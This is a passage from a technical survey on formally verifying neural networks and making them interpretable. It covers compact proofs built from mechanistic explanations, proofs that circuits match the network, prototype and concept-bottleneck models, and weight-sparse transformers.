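A good language can also prevent a less obvious mistake, in which a verifier proves something slightly different from what the engineer meant. Most vision software rescales an image before the network receives it. If the software divides each pixel value by 0.25, a change of 0.008 in the image becomes a change of 0.032 at the network's input. An engineer who writes 0.008 in a specification for the network alone will get a proof that covers only a quarter of the intended change in each pixel. CAISAR lets engineers include the rescaling in the specification. Rounding is harder to handle because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note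 that a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on how a computer rounds.

None of this supplies the missing definition. In a language like CAISAR's, an engineer could write

for every image x: if shows_pedestrian(x), then label(x) = "pedestrian"

A verifier cannot check this statement until someone defines *shows_pedestrian* in terms of pixels. The engineer could use a second, larger network as the definition, but a proof would then establish that the two networks agree, including on images the larger one misclassifies.

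A more promising idea is to describe the scene instead of the image. One group of competition problems uses an image generator, a network trained to draw what a car's camera would see with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Joining the two makes a single network with five inputs, and "a vehicle at about this distance" becomes a simple limit on one of them. The verifier has to prove that the estimate always stays close to the distance given to the generator.

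In 2026, the two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems of this kind, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. The pictures were at most 64 pixels wide, and each problem allowed the five numbers to vary only a little. Even so, these proofs address whether the network judges distance correctly, which an engineer wants to know, and not just whether its answer is stable.

The proofs cover only images the generator can produce. If it never produces a vehicle in fog, they do not apply to fog, and if it sometimes produces a grey smear in place of a vehicle, they require the second network to estimate the distance to the smear. Somebody therefore has to check that the generator's images are realistic and varied enough. The generator is also a trained network with no written definition of a vehicle, so the only way to do this at present is to compare samples of its images with real ones.

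## Does understanding a network's mechanism make it easier to verify?

The verifiers that prove local robustness use a network's arithmetic but no explanation of how it reaches its answers. Proofs about ordinary programs usually rely on such an explanation. For example, an engineer can prove that a calculator adds correctly by showing that it handles one column of digits and the carry correctly, because every sum is made of those steps. This is much quicker than trying every pair of numbers. If researchers knew how a trained network worked, they might be able to shorten proofs about it in the same way.

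Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a one-layer transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, so a computer can run the network on all of them and count the right answers. This proves the network's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but the method soon becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. With ten numbers, there are more than 10¹⁸ sequences.

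### Grouping the cases

The team trained 151 networks from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. They worked out how one network finds the largest number, then confirmed that the others work the same way. The network has one attention head, which gives each number a weight that depends almost entirely on the number's size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of 40. The head then copies the numbers into the output scores in proportion to their weights, so the largest number nearly always gets the highest score.

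Because the head computes a weighted average, a varied sequence behaves like a blend of simpler ones. Take the sequence 50, 20, 30, 40. The last number has a special role, because the network produces its answer at that position, so keep 50 and 40 fixed and ignore the order of the rest. Multiply the lead of the right answer over some wrong answer by the sum of the weights. The result is a fixed part *A* plus one part for each remaining number:

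A + B₂₀ + B₃₀ = ½(A + 2B₂₀) + ½(A + 2B₃₀)

The two brackets are the same quantity calculated for the sequences 50, 20, 20, 40 and 50, 30, 30, 40. If the network answers both correctly, both brackets are positive, so it must also answer the original sequence correctly.

A proof therefore has to examine only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose them. Order slightly affects the weights, so the proof assumes the least favourable order. If the network fails on one of these simple sequences, the proof counts every sequence that depends on it as wrong. The network may get many of those right, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the real accuracy.

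Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Group by largest, last and one other number | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group mostly by largest and last number | 2 million | 70.2% |
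| The same, with a cruder way of adding limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than 5 points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. The shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest, check only the worst case, and count the whole group as wrong if that case fails.

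The gap between the last two rows comes from the same weakness that interval arithmetic has. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the last number. If that number is even, the parts are 10 and 1 ± 0.1; if it is odd, they are 2 and 9 ± 0.1. The sum is never below 10.9. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, because it combines the 2 from the odd case with the 0.9 from the even case. If the proof first moves the predictable 1 or 9 into the other part, that part is always 11, and the bound becomes 11 − 0.1 = 10.9. People can make this move only if they know which part is predictable.

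Networks that fit the description more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. This moderately supports using proofs to grade explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends for mechanistic explanations in general. But the team already understood these networks well when they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no important new insight.

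### Small errors that a proof can't ignore

In these networks, the preference for larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the table of attention scores. A person explaining the network would reasonably ignore the other patterns, but a proof has to bound their effect.

The table is the product of several smaller tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately, they had to assume in the proof that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem is worse in deeper networks. If each of 50 steps could enlarge an error by 10 percent, a proof would have to allow for a final error 117 times as large as the original.

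In practice, such errors often partly cancel. A proof can rely on that only if someone can show why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation. They suggest replacing proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates might be useful, but they would lack the certainty that makes verification attractive.

### Beyond the largest of four numbers

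*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that learn to combine operations, such as the rotations and flips of a square. The paper found structure that earlier published explanations of these networks had missed, and its own explanation led to guarantees for a large fraction of the networks it examined. Many of the networks for which the proof failed turned out not to fit the explanation, so a failed proof can reveal that a convincing explanation is wrong.

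Someone had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary of features for many layers. The proof follows the gap between the network's activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction from layer to layer:

gap after a layer ≤ K × (gap before it) + new error in that layer

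*K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* were 2 in each of ten layers, an initial difference of 0.01 could grow to about 10. With current crosscoders, the method gives a meaningful limit for some single layers but not for a whole model, even one with only 33 million parameters that writes children's stories.

Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same unit, while the proof treats each unit as if only its strongest feature acted on it. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30 percent of a unit's input. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Researchers may be able to train explanations that are easier to use in proofs, though they have not yet eliminated the error.

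"Pedestrian" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest of four numbers". So even a perfect account of how a detector works could help prove only properties that people can already state exactly, such as robustness.

### Proving that an explanation matches the network

To use an explanation in a proof, one must show that it matches the network on every input the proof covers. Researchers usually test this on samples. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that such tests can be very misleading. In their example, a language model's features first indicate that a request is about cultivating a pathogen. Replacing one word with a synonym makes them indicate workplace culture instead. For GPT-2's autoencoders, changing one word replaced more than half of the 20 strongest features in the most affected layer.

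Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to prove an upper bound on how far each layer of GPT-2 could differ from its replacement, for all activations in a region around a set of paraphrases. The bound grew in later layers until, in their view, the features there no longer supported meaningful interpretation. Training one autoencoder to suit the verifier cut its bound by about 90 percent. Even then, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would remain. This is partly because GPT-2 itself changes its prediction of the next word for 21 percent of the one-word paraphrases. The proofs cover one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model.

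*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a method for proving that a circuit in a small vision network matches the whole network on every image in a stated set. The method places the network and a copy of the circuit side by side, feeds both the same input, and uses α,β-CROWN to prove that their output scores never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. To find the circuit, it starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

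The table compares these circuits with those found by a search that tests the same tolerance on sample images. A circuit "holds" if it stays within the tolerance for every small change to the images. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains camera images from a taxiing aircraft.

| Images | Sampling: time | Sampling: circuits that hold | Proof: time | Components (sampling, proof) |
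|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 s | 19% | 10 min | 13, 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 s | 47% | 50 min | 16, 19 |
| GTSRB | 0.1 s | 28% | 17 min | 29, 30 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 10% | 3 min | 6, 7 |

All the proved circuits are faithful by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits looked faithful but were not, which is a strong reason to doubt circuits that researchers have tested only on examples.

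A circuit search also requires choosing values for the components outside the circuit, commonly zero or an average. Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to work for any values those components could take across a set of similar images. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this requirement.

This work does not yet make a network easier to verify, because the verifier has to process the circuit as well as the network. It might save work overall if engineers wanted to prove many properties of the same images. If no score differs between the circuit and the network by more than δ, any label that leads by more than 2δ in the circuit also leads in the network, so later proofs could use the small circuit. Those proofs would apply only to the images for which the δ bound had been proved.

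Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address another weakness, which is that a circuit can change when researchers use different photographs to find it. Their method runs an existing search many times, each time on a random selection of the photographs, and keeps the components that nearly every run includes. If each run drops a photograph with probability *p* and a component must win more than a share τ of the runs, the result stays the same under any

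r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, removals or replacements, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 5. The guarantee is statistical, like the one from randomised smoothing, and it needs no verifier, so the method works on full-sized ImageNet classifiers. In one example, it kept units for teeth in the circuit for "African crocodile" and dropped a unit for birds. The stable circuits were up to 56 percent more accurate on unusual images. But a circuit can be stable and still rely on a shortcut. If every photograph of a bear contains snow, changing five of them will not remove the snow detector.

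### Explanations with a proof attached

A provable explanation of a single decision is a set of pixels that, if their values are kept, guarantees the same label however the other pixels change within given limits. Finding a small set requires a separate proof for each pixel the search tries to leave out.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed this up by merging units that behave alike. For each score, the smaller network outputs a range that always includes the original network's score, so a proof about the smaller network is also valid for the original. Their toy network has three inputs and gives label 2 a score of 46 and label 1 a score of 15. The table shows the effect of letting some inputs vary between 0 and 1.

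| Inputs held fixed | Network | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | Original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| Second and third | Three hidden units merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| Third only | Three hidden units merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| Third only | Two hidden units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

When the ranges overlap, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. On small image classifiers, this cut the time for an explanation by 36 to 56 percent. An explanation still took about two minutes for a handwritten digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign. Anchors, a popular method based on sampling, took about a second or less per image, but at most a quarter of its explanations were actually sufficient.

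With a 100-second limit, the explanations of digits averaged 204 of 784 pixels, half as many as without merging. These explanations show which pixels were enough for the classification, but not what the network detected in them.

The merging also shows that a faithful simplification can shorten a proof even if nobody understands it, because software found the units with similar outputs without using any information about what they meant. Human understanding helped Gross and colleagues because it led them to a simplification that was very nearly true for all inputs, while Bassan and colleagues need a new simplification for each image.

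The program that simplifies a network could also contain errors. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes producing two proofs that an independent program can check. One shows that the simplified network has the desired property, and the other that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. The researchers have not yet tested how much time or memory this saves.

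### Replacing the network with a program

Another option is to extract a readable program or decision tree from the network and verify that instead, since both are much easier to check. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below 40 metres, and each path through it covers a simple range of inputs. A tree with 1,000 paths therefore has only 1,000 cases to check, far fewer than even a small network can have.

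In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues automatically converted small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, into Python code. This produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The tasks were simple algorithms, such as adding two binary numbers, and each had an exact right answer.

In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that perform control tasks. One tree played a toy version of the video game Pong, and they proved that it would never lose. Its inputs were quantities such as the ball's position and speed. A tree that took the brightness of individual pixels as input would need an enormous number of tests to find the ball, and those tests would be no easier to interpret than a network's weights.

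A proof about the extracted program also doesn't apply to the network unless someone proves that the two agree. Engineers can avoid needing that second proof by running the program instead of the network, but then they have to accept whatever accuracy the program has. This tradeoff can be worthwhile for algorithms and simple controllers, but no comparable success exists for recognising objects in photographs.

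### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

People usually want the smallest circuit that explains a behaviour, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components that each output 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the components output 1, and its output always equals its second input, *y*. The first component outputs *y*, and the next two each output the first input, *x*. Those three components form a correct circuit because the two copies of *x* cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of *x* leaves a correct circuit with a single component. A search that removes one component at a time will miss this smaller circuit.

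Trying every possible circuit is impractical even for a network of 100 units, which has about 10³⁰ subsets of units. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that the search has the same kind of worst-case difficulty as verification. Even finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Many versions of the problem stay hard when the network has few layers, and many are also hard to approximate with guarantees. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, checking a single candidate is also a verification problem.

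Some less ambitious searches are fast. Adolfi and colleagues describe a search for a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it can't do without. The units are put in a list and removed from the front. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more unit must break it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a unit in about 20 checks for a million units. The circuit may still contain many useless units, but an engineer knows at least one place where interfering with it will have an effect.

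As with verification, these theorems don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case results are still a fair guide, because existing circuit searches often find different circuits in the same network, or circuits that are not faithful. That evidence is ambiguous, since searches would also find different circuits if a network had several equally good ones.

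Hadad and colleagues have more direct evidence from small networks. They look for groups of components where every valid circuit must include at least one component from each group. If the groups are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}, a valid circuit needs at least two components, and the only pair that could work is A and C. In some of their runs, the ordinary one-at-a-time search found a circuit of the minimum size implied by the groups, which proves that no smaller one exists. The search was manageable in these cases. Most of the time went into proving that each candidate circuit matched the network, which is why a circuit of about 19 filters for 32 × 32 pixel images took 50 minutes to find.

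## Can a powerful learned system be built to be readable from the start?

Finding a faithful circuit in a trained network takes a long time, even when the network is small. Developers could instead constrain a network before training so that people can follow what it learns. How well this can work depends on why current networks are hard to read, which researchers have debated for more than a decade.

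### Does opacity come from the method or the subject?

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (Muehlhauser, MIRI, 2013) summarises a common view. Testing gives some confidence in any system, but people can check a system in more ways if they can also inspect it. However, the most powerful methods tend to be the hardest to inspect. A neural network's behaviour is spread across its weights, while a logic-based system stores its knowledge as statements with exact meanings. On this view, people who want reliable AI should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque ones clearer.

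Muehlhauser then raised doubts about the view he had summarised. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities), but he was not sure that 100,000 rules would be clearer than 100,000 nodes. A person can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a statement, which may not be possible with the rules. The names of the parts also matter, because a rule such as "if x₄₁₇ and not x₉₀₂, then x₃₃" is precise but useless to a reader who doesn't know what the symbols stand for.

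By 2023, critics on the forum LessWrong often called large neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices", and some, including Yudkowsky, wanted developers to look for a more readable system. The pseudonymous 1a3orn replied in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that a much better alternative probably does not exist, because evolution and engineers have both found general intelligence only in large numbers of simple connected units. Of the known systems of this kind, networks built from matrix operations are by far the easiest to study. Neurons in a brain fire at different times and the strength of their connections is hard to measure, but researchers can copy an artificial network's weights from a file.

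1a3orn also argued that most of the difficulty of reading a network comes from what it learns. A model that predicts all kinds of text as well as GPT-4 must represent a great deal about the world, so any other type of model with that skill would also be very hard to read at first.

One commenter pointed out that evolution never selected brains for being easy to read, so the argument from evolution is weak evidence about readable designs. The commenter suggested comparing designs by how many unlabelled parts they have and how well those parts are separated. A system that stores its model of the world apart from its judgements of what is desirable is easier to study than one that mixes them, even if nobody can read either. But the commenter expected little benefit from changing the format alone. An image classifier written as five million lines of Python, with a million meaningless variable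 names, would be only somewhat clearer than a network with 100 million weights. Another participant replied that code would still be easier to prove things about and to rewrite more clearly.

Part of this disagreement is about words. If someone designed a learning method together with tools that made its results readable, one side would say that matrices had turned out to be readable, and the other would say that someone had found an alternative to inscrutable matrices. The substantive part is whether two equally capable systems can differ greatly in how readable they are.

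### Three rules instead of 130 factors

The best evidence that readable models can match opaque ones comes from tables of data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learned model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for

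- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

The algorithm that found these rules minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A short model also has fewer places for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 percent chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent.

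However, experts designed COMPAS, which is not a neural network, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her own work on New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. The performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent, but being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data, which improved predictions more than any change of algorithm.

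Rudin's explanation relies on the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. She presents this as a theory, and finding the simple model can still take a lot of computation.

In a table, people have already identified and named the features, such as "age", before training begins. The pixels of a photograph have no such names, and a model that used only five of them would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She proposes defining it by how experts explain their own judgements. For example, a birdwatcher points to a bird's head and says which species has a head like that.

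### This bird looks like that bird

Rudin and her colleagues built a network that works in roughly this way. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, begins with an ordinary convolutional network that turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers in each cell. It also learns ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. A prototype is a list of numbers that represents a typical part, such as a sparrow's head. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell in the grid and converts the squared distance *d²* into a similarity score:

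similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here *ε* is a tiny constant. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for one of that species' head prototypes scored 3.954, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.02. The best match for a Brewer's sparrow head prototype scored 1.447, a squared distance of about 0.31.

The last layer adds up the similarities. It starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and training adjusts these weights later. With the starting weights, the two head prototypes alone would give

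- clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23
- Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

During training, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the reader can look at the picture each score is based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird classified as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of known clay-coloured sparrows.

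Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes. The largest drop they reported was 3.5 percentage points. They cropped the photographs around the birds, which made the task easier by removing most of the background.

The readable part of the system does determine the label, which depends only on the similarity scores. But an ordinary convolutional network calculates the lists of numbers that determine those scores, and nobody can read that calculation. If two heads match, the reader can't tell whether the network compared their shape, colour, texture or something else. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that JPEG compression, which people barely notice, can change how well an image matches a prototype.

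Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on prototype models and found many such problems. In one bird classifier, image parts and prototypes that looked quite different to people had similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993. Early models also learned many near-duplicate prototypes, and some prototypes showed only background.

A background prototype is a fault, but people can see it. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which marks the type of X-ray machine. Unlike an ordinary network, a prototype model that made the same mistake might show the word in one of its prototypes, and a radiologist could then remove that prototype.

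Later designs fix some of the problems. One can decline to answer when nothing matches well, and another treats colour separately so that the reader knows when colour matters. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, get more varied prototypes by grouping features from vision foundation models. This improves the pictures that people see, but the comparison then depends on a foundation model that nobody can read.

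Most research still concerns narrow tasks, such as telling bird species apart. Elhadri and colleagues found that few people use prototype models in practice and that the number of papers meeting their criteria fell after 2023.

### Naming the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model requires the network to describe an image in words that people have chosen before it assigns a label. Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues popularised the design in 2020. It has two steps:

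concepts = *g*(image), then label = *f*(concepts)

To classify birds, "Concept Bottleneck Models" used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. A reader can see which concepts the network detected and how each one affected the label. An expert can also correct a concept and get a new label. For example, a doctor can add a bone spur that the network missed in a knee X-ray. Engineers could write *f*, the function that maps concepts to a label, as ordinary rules and verify them.

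The bird model was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The main drawback was that people had to label the concepts in the training data. Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this labelling in 2023 by using a language model to propose concepts and CLIP to score them. Their version reached about 72 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

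Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose an animal classifier has a single concept, "striped", and training leads it to score zebras at 0.90 and tigers at 0.80. A reader would interpret both scores as "striped", but the classifier's second step can tell the animals apart with a threshold at 0.85, so the score also encodes the species.

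Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in 2021. They trained a model to score images on two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and then used the scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Both concepts were false for all of these digits, so the scores should have been useless, but the predictions were well above chance.

Leakage may explain some of the bird model's accuracy. When Koh and colleagues trained the two steps separately, with *f* learning from the true concepts, accuracy was about 76 percent. Training both steps together raised it to 80 percent, but also allowed extra information in the scores to improve accuracy. Developers can prevent much of the leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second step, but this usually lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs recover the lost accuracy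 by adding unnamed units beside the named ones, which lets part of the decision bypass the readable concepts.

Language models need unnamed units even more, because no short list of concepts could determine the next word. When Chung-En Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to an eight-billion-parameter language model, they kept a set of unnamed units next to it.

The first step, *g*, is also as hard to read as any other network. In 2021, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to check where concept scores came from, and found that a concept's score often did not depend on the part of the image that the concept named. Engineers who built a pedestrian detector with concepts such as "head" and "legs" would therefore still have to define a head in pixels. But they could see from the list of concepts that "wheelchair" was missing, and add it before the car reached the road.

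### Layers that explain themselves

Another approach changes the arithmetic in every layer so that the whole calculation can be summarised exactly for each image. In a B-cos network, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2022, a unit with inputs *x* and weights *w* (scaled to length 1) outputs

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

The first factor shrinks the output unless the inputs point in the same direction as the weights. With B = 1 the output is an ordinary weighted sum, and larger values of B penalise a poor match more. To produce a high score for the correct label, training has to align the weights with patterns that occur in images of that label.

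For any one image, each layer of a B-cos network is a table of multipliers. Multiplying the tables together gives, for each label, one number per pixel value. The label's score is exactly the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its number. Displayed as a picture, these numbers often resemble the object, and no second program is needed to estimate them. On ImageNet, B-cos versions of several standard convolutional networks came within about two percentage points of the originals' accuracy, and Böhle and colleagues later extended the method to vision transformers.

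An exact sum shows how the score adds up for one photograph, but not what would happen in another. Take a unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The explanation attributes all of it to the first input and none to the second. But if the second input drops to 0, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3. The explanation does not show that the second input was lowering the output, because the multipliers themselves depend on the image.

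### Transformers with few connections

Prototype and concept models make the last step readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make every step readable. They trained small language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they kept a smaller share as training went on, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

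The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with every other component held at its average activation.

The complete circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early unit is positive after any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a reader could trace nearly everything that affects them.

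Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. This is the best evidence on the dispute about matrices. Both models learned from the same kind of data, yet one was much easier to read, so how a network learns affects how readable it is, at least for small models and simple tasks. That counts against 1a3orn's suggestion that opacity has little or nothing to do with deep learning itself. But the readable model is still made of matrices, so neither side was entirely right.

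Another circuit led to a prediction about when the model would fail. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give only 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket in 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the team tested long lists, the complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because the team had not used these inputs to find the circuit.

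Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, which are trained to be readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a sparse model wider improves the trade-off between ability and readability, but even in these small models, the more complex circuits contain units with several roles.

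### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A sparse model may be easier to read, but the circuit researchers extract from it can still be wrong. Drori trained similar models on children's stories (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, 2026). Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary one, as Gao and colleagues had found, but the search for circuits also found some for things the model does not do.

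One test used a nonsense task that the model had never learned, which was to predict "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. Removing enough of a network can evidently create a new mechanism, so a small circuit that performs a task is weak evidence that the full network performs it the same way.

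Drori then ran the search 100 times on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every sentence had one male and one female name, so matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite gender to the second predicted the pronoun equally well. The runs often found only the second rule. That rule always fails when both names have the same gender, but the complete model was right in 81 percent of such cases.

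These results don't directly refute OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori thinks using averages may be more faithful, but it led to much larger circuits in Drori's models, with around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can understand single weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not.

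For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves 0.002 of that increase, the rule accounts for 80 percent of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.009, only 10 percent of the effect lies outside the rule. The test requires at least 75 percent in the first case and at most 25 percent in the second, so this rule would pass if it also applied to no more than half of the text.

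| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison, between Drori's two models, supports sparse training. But at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable short rule. The test also shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

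### Fewer active units, and the case of images

Developers can also limit how many units are active at once, rather than how many connections exist. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. The main processing block in each layer has 8,192 units, but only 8 can be active for any token. To measure readability, they had a language model describe each of 100 units from the text that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the unit would respond to new passages. It guessed correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for units in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for chance.

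The readable model needed eight times as many units per layer as the ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models and found that cutting the number of active units from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. If this held for large models, sparse activations would take far less compute than sparse weights, but nobody has shown that it does. The attention layers also remain dense.

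In one story about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, 11 units were enough to preserve 95 percent of the probability of the word "eat". Removing those units left 20 percent of the probability, so other units also contributed.

Ordinary networks may be less tangled than these comparisons suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those sparse autoencoders produce. This gives some support to 1a3orn's view that better tools might achieve more than a new architecture.

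All of this work on sparse training concerns text, and the evidence on images is less encouraging. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from a vision transformer that had already been trained on ImageNet. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for individual labels did not shrink. They took up about 15 percent of the network's nodes before pruning and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more afterwards. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

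Zhang's result shows that developers cannot make an image classifier readable just by deleting weights after training. Training one with few connections from the start, as Gao and colleagues did with code, could still work, because such a network might organise its features differently.

### Does the accuracy argument extend beyond tables?

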